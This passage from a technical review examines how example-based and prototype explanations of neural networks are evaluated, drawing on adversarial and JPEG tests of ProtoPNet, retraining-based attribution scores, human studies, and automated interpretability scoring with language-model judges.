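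Whether a measure passed or failed was also partly a matter of judgment. Distance on the last layer passed with a correlation of 0.62 on Segment. The dot product had almost the same correlation there (0.61) but failed because its correlation on Vehicle, another dataset of measurements, was 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs.

### The extractor and the rule, crossed

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez claimed that the extractor and the explanation method play orthogonal roles but never varied both at once. Hanawa and colleagues varied both, though not to test that claim. If the two parts contribute separately, moving from raw input to the last hidden layer should help every similarity rule by the same amount.

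Subtracting the averages in the table, which the paper does not do, gives gains on the class test of 0.265 for distance, 0.219 for cosine and 0.243 for the dot product. These gains are close, especially given the wide spreads, but the raw-input averages include logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. The next table shows the same subtraction for the seven neural networks only.

| Dataset and network | Distance | Cosine | Dot product |
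|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | +0.49 | +0.49 | +0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | +0.74 | +0.70 | +0.91 |
| TREC | +0.19 | +0.16 | +0.60 |
| AGNews | +0.45 | +0.38 | +0.61 |
| Vehicle | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Segment | +0.04 | +0.06 | −0.20 |
| Average | +0.29 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

The averages are now even closer, but they are misleading because the dot product's large gains and its losses happen to cancel out. It gains far more than distance and cosine on the text datasets but loses 0.20 on Segment, while distance and cosine gain similar amounts on every dataset. The extractor and the rule look independent only when we switch between distance and cosine, which already mostly agree.

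The other tests also depend on the combination. On the last layer, distance and cosine pass the randomisation test and the dot product fails. On the subclass test, moving from raw input to the last layer changes the averages by −0.013, +0.015 and −0.062, so an extractor that helps to find the right class gives little or no help in finding the right subclass. This is plausible, because training a network to separate two merged groups doesn't require its last layer to keep the subclasses within each group apart.

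### When similar patches don't look similar

ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to make predictions, so the user sees comparisons that the network actually makes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this isn't enough, because "this looks like that" informs the user only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on photographs of birds.

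The "Head on Stomach" experiment started with a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's head. An optimiser then searched for small changes to the pixels that would raise the prototype's similarity to another part of the image, such as the stomach, and lower its similarity to the head. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to see. The network still classified the species correctly, but the head prototype now matched the stomach.

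They tested the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted it as a success if it moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes to another place. It succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

In the other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved the training pictures of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when pictures come from different sources. The compression is barely visible. After training, they compared compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test picture. Without the compression, the similarity to the strongest prototype dropped sharply, and other prototypes often replaced it as the strongest.

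ResNet-18's accuracy also dropped, from 80.19% when the test pictures had the same compression as the training pictures to 44.75% when no test pictures were compressed. Only about half of the test pictures differ between these two sets, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 71 points. The network had learned to recognise those species partly by the compression, but its explanations still showed one bird's head next to another, so a user would have had no way of knowing that compression affected the predictions.

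The remedies helped but did not solve either problem. Adversarial training, which means training the network on deliberately altered pictures, reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 points, from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. The remedy for the JPEG problem was to compress each training picture with a probability of one half, whatever the species. ResNet-18's accuracy was then 74.70% on the partly compressed test set and 76.32% on the original one. The prototype similarities became less erratic, though not entirely stable.

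Hoffmann and colleagues present this as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Researchers already knew that both kinds of noise can mislead neural networks. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, because strange matches are easy to spot in bird pictures, but users may not know what a sensible match looks like in a medical image. Elhadri and colleagues describe a later prototype network that still gave similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that may look unrelated to people.

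In both experiments, the explanation layer showed the similarities the classifier used. The problem was in the extractor, which can place two patches close together for reasons that aren't visible in the patches.

### How many prototypes justify a prediction?

The explanation layer can also mislead by leaving out prototypes that matter. Soria and colleagues give the example of two penguin images that had the same strongest prototype match but showed different species. They propose adding information until the explanation is sufficient, meaning it guarantees the predicted class.

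When an explanation lists the strongest matches, it fixes the similarity of every prototype it shows. Each hidden prototype can have any similarity from zero up to the weakest one shown. For each rival class, the algorithm sets every hidden prototype's similarity to whichever end of this range helps the rival most. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the explanation is sufficient. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the next strongest prototype and repeats the check.

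In the penguin network, the first image matches the five prototypes with strengths 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The weights for emperor are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0, and the weights for royal are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15. If the user sees only the strongest match, the 8, the other strengths could be as high as 8. In the worst case they are 8, 8, 8 and 0, which gives emperor 216 points and royal 120, so one prototype isn't sufficient. If the user also sees the 3, the hidden strengths can't exceed 3. The worst case then gives emperor 81 and royal 95, so the network must predict royal. The added prototype, the emperor's neck patch, counts against this prediction, but seeing it helps because it limits how strong the remaining evidence for emperor can be.

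Sufficient explanations for real networks need many more prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
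| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual explanations, which show about ten prototypes, are misleading for these networks. That conclusion is too strong for Stanford Cars, where predictions need 12.3 prototypes on average, so many could need fewer than ten. The check is also deliberately pessimistic. It covers every combination of similarities within the allowed ranges, including combinations that no photograph could produce, so fewer prototypes might be enough for real images. As Soria and colleagues acknowledge, though, an explanation with 217 bird prototypes is no use to a person.

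They also tried their triangle-inequality method, which builds explanations from pairs, each giving the distance between one patch and one prototype. Explanations of correct predictions needed an average of 6.6 pairs on CIFAR-10 and 670.9 on the bird photographs, where wrong predictions needed all 98,000. Wrong predictions needed larger explanations on every dataset where the two could be compared, so a large sufficient explanation might be a sign that the network is unsure.

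A sufficient explanation would not have prevented the JPEG problem. Its conditions apply to the embedding, so the guarantee holds whether the embedding reflects the shape of a beak or the compression of the file.

### Removing training cases and retraining

When nearest neighbours or influential cases are chosen after a prediction, there is no such calculation to check. If the explanation claims that certain training cases shaped the prediction, the most direct test is to remove those cases, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes.

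The standard version is the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a new network on each subset and record its output for the test input, such as the loss.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each output, normally by adding up the scores of the cases in the subset.
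4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Suppose an attribution method scores four training cases 5, 3, 1 and −2 for their effect on the network's confidence in a prediction. There are six possible subsets that keep two of these cases.

| Scores of the cases kept | Predicted (sum) | Confidence after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 8 | 0.90 |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
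| 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 and −2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 and −2 | −1 | 0.45 |

The method gets two neighbouring pairs the wrong way round, and the score is 0.89. A perfect ranking would score 1.

This test comes closer to testing the claim behind influential examples than any of the minimal tests, but it has two gaps. Suppose again that the training data contains 20 near-identical copies of a scan. If each subset keeps a random half of the data, the chance that a given subset omits all 20 copies is about one in a million, so the test would almost never show what happens without that scan. The score also covers the whole training set, so a method could rank most cases well and still be wrong about the three that the user sees.

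Zhang and colleagues point out that the score has a more basic limitation. It can't evaluate attributions for one particular trained network, because each retrained network has different parameters from the one the user asked about. A high score shows that the method captures how this kind of network usually responds to its data, but it doesn't show why this network made this prediction.

They also tested whether a stand-in network can supply the attributions when the original is inaccessible. A stand-in with the same architecture worked well even when its size differed, but one with a different architecture did not, even after it was trained to imitate the original's outputs. This is a reason to doubt example-based explanations that take their embeddings from an unrelated network, even if its predictions match the original's.

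### Similarity against gradients

Gradients take a lot of compute for large models, so it matters whether simple similarity finds the same examples. Recent comparisons suggest that similarity often performs just as well on practical tasks but finds different examples.

*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, compares attribution methods with safety filters such as Llama-Guard. The table shows the scores of three attribution methods on the easier, "homogeneous" version of that test, where higher is better. Representation similarity compares hidden states, and the other two compare gradients.

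| Model | Representation similarity | Gradient dot product | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.672 | 0.522 | 0.584 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.759 | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.371 | 0.567 |

Representation similarity beat both simple gradient rules on all three models. LESS, a more elaborate gradient method, scored slightly higher than representation similarity on Pythia (0.704) but not on Llama-3.2-1B (0.695). In the harder, "heterogeneous" version, representation similarity fell to 0.585 on the largest model. Representation similarity also outperformed gradient methods that need more compute at selecting fine-tuning data, though the ranking of methods varied by task.

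These tests measure usefulness. A method that selects similar examples has an advantage when the task is to find more data of a certain kind, whether or not the data it finds influenced the model.

Some similarity baselines for image generators don't use the generator. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) includes one that compares pictures by their CLIP embeddings, and notes that its estimate is independent of the generator. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses similar baselines alongside gradient methods and an "unlearning" method, which fine-tunes the generator to forget a picture and measures how its losses change. CLIP similarity would fail the randomisation test because scrambling the generator leaves the ranking unchanged. It could still get a positive linear datamodeling score if training pictures that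 look similar also tend to be influential.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods are based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or shared words. Their rankings of the training documents agreed moderately within each type but little between types. Agreement between types varied by task, although the pattern was stable across models.

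They suggest that different methods perform similarly in practice because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ. But pairwise agreement and rank correlation measure nearly the same thing. Kendall's τ, one of their correlation measures, equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order (ignoring ties). If two methods agree on 60% of pairs, τ is 0.2, which describes the same weak agreement even though 60% sounds better.

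Gradients can reflect an example's format more than its content. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared gradients between language-model benchmarks, using both matching and different answer formats. After they corrected for noise, the cosine similarity was near 0.4 when the formats matched and near 0 when they differed, even if the content was the same. When LESS selected training data for a target task, it picked too many examples in that task's answer format. Format may in fact matter in training, but someone who sees a history question explained by another history question could assume that the shared subject mattered, when the match may be due to both being multiple choice.

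### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders even if neither contains a mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) study this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, for explanations that score or select parts of the input, such as words. They call two criteria "rank-non-equivalent" if, for the same prediction, one can rank explanation A above B while the other ranks B above A.

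Two common criteria show how this happens. To test sufficiency, an evaluator keeps only the selected words and checks whether the model's score stays high. To test comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes the selected words and checks whether the score falls. Suppose the model adds 0.6 to its score if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and adds 0.3 if it contains "cheap". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

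| Explanation | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "Superb" | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "Cheap" | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Exact measurements of sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the two words differently. "Superb" is the better explanation by sufficiency because it preserves more of the score, but "cheap" is better by comprehensiveness because removing "superb" changes nothing while "excellent" remains.

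Shanklin and colleagues describe each criterion by what is compared, what counts as a good result, and how the results are combined. They rewrote eight criteria in this form and sorted them into three groups. The first group tests whether the explanation's numbers match the changes in the model's score, the second whether the score depends on the selected features, and the third whether those features are enough to support the score. The disagreement arises because an explanation includes no statement of which property it is meant to have. More accurate measurement won't settle it, so someone has to decide which property matters for the intended use.

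One example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, giving the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with Shapley values, which divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference applicant's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the risk score by 4. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

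The law doesn't specify how to divide such joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender would need to justify the Shapley method in light of the notices' purpose, which is to help applicants improve or correct their records, but they don't claim the method is wrong. They find stronger grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the approval threshold.

The framework covers only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it excludes retraining. Because it is limited to evidence from outputs, it also can't be used to decide whether faithfulness should mean matching the model's internal computation. This matters for prototype networks, whose explanations are claims about that computation.

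The same ambiguity affects examples, though. If the training data contains 20 copies of a scan, showing one of them as an explanation could mean that the network would have made the same prediction with only that copy, or that it would have made a different prediction without it. Retraining might well confirm the first claim and refute the second.

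## Do examples help people understand a model?

Liedeker and colleagues asked participants what they thought of an explanation. But people can like an explanation without learning from it, so many studies measure task performance instead. Participants might pick the image that activates a unit, predict the output of the whole model, or spot its mistakes. A good result on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

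### Which image activates the unit?

The usual test for single units comes from Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picks the one that strongly activates the unit. If all nine strongly activating images contain stripes, and only one of the new photographs does, the choice is easy. Random guessing would give the correct answer 50% of the time.

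The units were channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Some participants saw photographs as reference images, and other participants saw synthetic "feature visualisations", which an algorithm makes by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise the unit's activity. Supporters of the synthetic images expected them to isolate what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph also contains unrelated things.

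In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with real photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no reference images. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people, and people scored only slightly higher on units that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones.

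The number of examples mattered a lot. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, their accuracy was 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible, so 92% is close to an upper limit. The task also doesn't require people to know exactly what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will still pick the right photograph nearly every time, because the eyes and the dog usually appear together.

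### Which part of the image matters?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed this by making the task harder. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy, the square reduces the unit's activity as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activates the unit more. Someone who thinks the unit responds to whole dogs now has no good way to choose between a copy with the eyes covered and one with the legs covered.

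Each of the five groups had 50 crowd workers. Accuracy was about 67% with real photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and 60% with no reference images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would have been right about 63% of the time.

The examples therefore added about 7 points here, compared with about 40 in the original task. Careless crowd workers probably don't explain the smaller gain, because Zimmermann and colleagues reproduced the main result of the original task on the same platform. The two lead researchers also took the harder test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd. The squares had a fixed size, so they often can't have covered the important feature exactly, which may have made the task needlessly hard. Still, people seem able to use top examples to recognise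 the kind of image a unit prefers without learning much about which part of the image is responsible.

### Nine models and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reuses the original task to test whether units get easier to understand as networks improve. It covers 767 units from nine networks, which range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

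With real photographs, participants scored about 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, and two recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no clear relationship to how well people understood their units. Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both.

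This result applies only to single units. A larger network might represent a feature clearly as a combination of many units, and the test would miss it. The paper acknowledges its assumption that features correspond to single units.

Harder versions of the test gave more worrying results. For two networks, the researchers kept the same reference images but drew the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activity instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit strongly, since only about 10,000 images in a collection of a million would activate it more. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were real photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. It dropped further at the 95th percentile. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

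The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and another lower down. They found that activity tapers off smoothly with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the unit's behaviour should be similar at both levels. That doesn't quite follow, because the unit described earlier, which prefers traffic lights to other red things, could also have a smooth distribution. Either way, a high score with top examples only shows that people can predict the unit at its extremes.

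Of the study's more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed the quality checks. The study released its data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI) so that others could look for automatic scores that agree with people. This was partly because of cost, as testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000.

The researchers tested two simple predictors of people's accuracy, which were whether a unit's activity is concentrated in one spot of the image and whether the unit is active on only a few images. Neither had a meaningful relationship with accuracy. Anyone using the dataset also has to allow for noise in the human scores. Thirty people judged each unit, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

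### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Knowing what one unit responds to may not help anyone decide whether to trust a prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested more directly whether explanations help with that decision. They showed 320 lay people an image, the label a classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence, and asked them to accept or reject the label. One group saw nothing else, one also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class, and three saw a heatmap highlighting part of the image. One of the heatmaps didn't use the classifier and only marked the most eye-catching object.

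The images came from ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The classifier had labeled a third of the images correctly and a third incorrectly. The rest were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them almost invisibly to make the classifier fail.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Stanford Dogs |
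|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Random guessing would have scored 50%, but rejecting every label would have scored about 67% because two-thirds of the labels were wrong. Every group beat that higher score on ImageNet, but none reached it on the dog images.

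Nearest neighbours did best on ImageNet. Their advantage was significant over GradCAM and the eye-catching heatmap, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage over the confidence score alone. This comparison may understate the value of examples, because before each question every participant saw a short definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. Even the group given no explanation had seen examples, so the study measures what the *nearest* examples add to random ones.

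On the dog images, people were significantly worse at judging whether the classifier's label was right when they saw neighbours than when they saw the confidence score alone. The neighbours always come from the predicted class, so if the classifier confuses two similar breeds, the neighbours will look much like the dog in the picture, and a lay person will have little reason to reject the label. On ImageNet, the neighbours of a misclassified image more often look obviously different from it. For example, when the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked.

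The result for dogs reverses if we leave out the adversarial images and weight the others by how often they occur in the dataset. People with neighbours then scored 82.88%, more than any other group and slightly more than the 81.14% from automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold. This may be partly because participants with explanations tended to accept labels more often (except with the eye-catching heatmap). Most labels in this weighted mix are right, so accepting more of them raises accuracy even if people are no better at spotting errors. Accepting more labels can't explain the ImageNet result, because neighbours also improved people's rejection of adversarial labels there by about 4 points.

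Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether three automatic scores predicted people's accuracy. The scores measure how well a heatmap overlaps a box that a person drew around the object. The highest correlation with accuracy was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet. For GradCAM on the dog dataset and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

This is a serious problem for those three scores, but they apply only to heatmaps. The study tested no automatic score for examples. The correlations also cover only correctly classified images, because the boxes mark the true class, so they can't show whether a score predicts how well an explanation helps people catch mistakes. Some images had as few as two participants per explanation, which would weaken any correlation.

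### Typical examples against near ones

A more recent study suggests that some examples are better than the nearest ones for catching errors. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, gave 98 English speakers a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and asked whether each reading was right. Half of the 36 readings were wrong. Everyone saw three training images of the predicted digit. For one group, these were the nearest neighbours under COLE, the weighting method from the work on twin systems. For the other group, they were the images closest to the average picture of that digit, compared only in regions that mattered to the network.

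| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Readings judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Rating of wrong readings (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct readings (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.68 | 12.93 |

The gain in accuracy is about two more digits out of 36, and it probably came from the contrast between a misread digit and a typical example. If the network misreads a strange 4 as a 6, the 4's nearest neighbours among the 6s may be strange too, but a typical 6 makes the mismatch obvious.

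The typical examples were on average further from the digit in question than the nearest neighbours (6.87 against 4.92), so scoring examples by closeness to the input would have ranked the less useful set higher, while scoring them by closeness to the class average would have ranked it lower. But typical examples may help people catch an error without explaining it, and the strange 6s might better explain why the network misread the digit. The study also had no group without examples, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

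### Three questions about prototypes

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) split the claim "this looks like that" into three questions for crowd workers. They trained six prototype networks on pictures of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. For comparison, they added ACE, a method that groups similar image patches but doesn't classify anything.

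The first question was whether a prototype marks a relevant part of its subject, such as a bird's head, and not the background. The second was whether the prototype resembles the region it matched in a new image. For both questions, workers saw two candidates from different methods and could accept either, both or neither, so a worker clicking at random would accept half of them. The third question was whether workers could predict the network's decision from its ten strongest prototypes.

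| Method | Prototype acceptable | Resembles matched region | Decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
| SPARROW | 51.79% | 36.74% | 85.40% |
| ProtoTree | 89.56% | 34.97% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.18% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoPool | 61.11% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| ACE | 53.25% | 30.56% | not applicable |

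TesNet's prototypes were nearly always acceptable, but workers saw a resemblance between the prototype and the matched region less than half the time. They saw one even less often with the other networks. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that small changes to an image's pixels can produce strange matches, but the poor matches here occurred on ordinary images.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that this happens because a network can classify an image correctly as long as the image is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it is far from all of them. One version of TesNet had a single prototype for each of seven kinds of cats and dogs. It classified about 88% of images correctly, although its prototypes barely resembled the regions they matched.

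The high scores for predicting decisions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Workers saw a class number and a relative confidence next to each prototype, and the instructions explained that the network's choice depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. Workers could therefore add up the confidences for each class without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool was harder because each of its prototypes came with three classes.

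The test also excluded every image for which the network would have decided differently using only the ten strongest prototypes. With ten prototypes, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird pictures stayed the same, while most of ProtoPNet's did. Soria and colleagues needed far more prototypes for the same kind of pictures, but they were guarding against the worst case among the hidden prototypes, whereas Davoodi and colleagues removed those prototypes.

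### Predicting the model's output

Simulation means predicting a model's output with the help of an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model will do with an altered input. Counterfactual simulation makes it harder to read the answer off the explanation, as workers could with the numbered prototypes.

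Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used both versions of the test to compare five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. They found clear improvements in only two cases, LIME on tabular data and their own prototype method in the counterfactual test. The prototype result is some of the best evidence that examples can teach people how a model behaves, though it comes from a single method tested by the researchers who designed it.

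*Proto-lm* (2023) describes a language model with built-in prototypes. People tried to reproduce the model's answers with no explanation, with the prototypes the model selected, or with random prototypes, a control that most studies lack. The selected prototypes helped more than the random ones, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing more examples.

### What ratings can't show

Hase and Bansal also asked users to rate the explanations, and the ratings didn't predict which explanations helped in the simulation tests. In Ford and Keane's study, typical examples made people faster and more accurate, but ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. Both groups rated explanations of correct readings as more helpful (about 4.4 out of 5) than those of wrong ones (about 3.2), although people most need help with the wrong ones. Buçinca, Lin and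 colleagues (2020) give a similar warning in the title of their paper on a nutrition task, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*.

Some of the newest human studies still depend on ratings. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares automatically chosen prototypes with hand-picked ones for explaining a simulated racing car's actions. People rated the two about equally for acceleration and slightly preferred the hand-picked ones for the other actions. This suggests that an algorithm can replace the person who picks prototypes, but similar ratings don't show that people can predict the car's next move equally well from either set.

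*ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images instead of retrieving them, combines ratings of visual similarity with a matching task. Participants saw an image and two explanations, and chose the explanation that matched the image better. One explanation was built from the classes the network activated most strongly, and the other from random classes. Participants did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. But if the image shows a dog and only one explanation contains dogs, a participant can choose correctly without learning anything about the network.

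## Can a machine judge replace the human one?

Showing every unit to 30 people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another model do the rating. For language models, they usually do this indirectly. One model describes a unit based on its activating examples, and researchers then test how well a second model can use the description.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure at OpenAI. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, wrote a short explanation, and then predicted the neuron's activity from that explanation. OpenAI released explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names one other widely used system, Delphi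 from the research group EleutherAI, and puts its cost at about 1/150 of OpenAI's.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, set out the methods behind Delphi. The judge always gets a description of the unit, but its task varies:

- *Simulation*: predict how strongly the unit responds to each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.
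- *Detection*: read several whole passages and pick out the ones that activate the unit anywhere.
- *Fuzzing*: read passages with some tokens marked, and decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

Suppose the description is "positions in American football, especially tight end". In detection, the judge should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, it should reject a passage about football coaches if the marked word is "about", because that word doesn't fit the description even though the topic does.

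Simulation costs the most because it needs an answer for every token. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a version in which the judge rates each token from 0 to 9. One run on 400 neurons took about 280,000 answers, or 700 per neuron. Detection and fuzzing need only one answer per passage, so they can cover far more of a unit's activity for the same money.

Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation but don't fully reproduce its scores. Across 600 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Fuzzing is probably closer because, like simulation, it depends on which token activates the latent.

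### Why a low score may blame the description

A unit can score badly because it has no clear pattern, because the description misses the pattern, or because the judge can't apply the description. Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which a latent's score varies widely depending on which passages the describing model saw. Each score is the fraction of answers that were correct, and guessing would get about 0.5.

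| Latent | Passages shown to the describing model | Resulting description | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Random activating passages | Buffers and zones, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| First | Strongest passages only | The concept of a buffer | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Second | Random activating passages | Words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession | 0.57 | 0.54 |
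| Second | Strongest passages only | Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Anyone with only the third description would probably dismiss the second latent as meaningless, even though a better description yields 89% correct answers. Random sampling produced the better description for the first latent and the worse one for the second, so using one sampling method for every unit would not solve the problem.

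Scores also depend on the judge. Paulo and colleagues report that a smaller judge gives significantly lower scores to the same kind of explanations. Some units are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by what activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6.

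Other units may have a clear pattern that nobody can put into words. OpenAI warned that neurons might represent concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore drops the requirement for a description. It defines a latent as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell which examples activate it, much as people recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it. This definition allows researchers to score the examples directly.

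### The Machine Interpretability Score

A direct test already existed for images. In this two-alternative task, people see the images that activate a unit most and least strongly, then decide which of two new images activates it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human participants with DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look. DreamSim embeds each image with several image networks and compares the embeddings by cosine similarity. Its developers fine-tuned it on human similarity judgments.

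Let E⁺ be nine strongly activating images, E⁻ nine weakly activating ones, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new pictures. If f is DreamSim's similarity, then

s(q, E) = the average of f(q, e) over the nine images e in E

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)).

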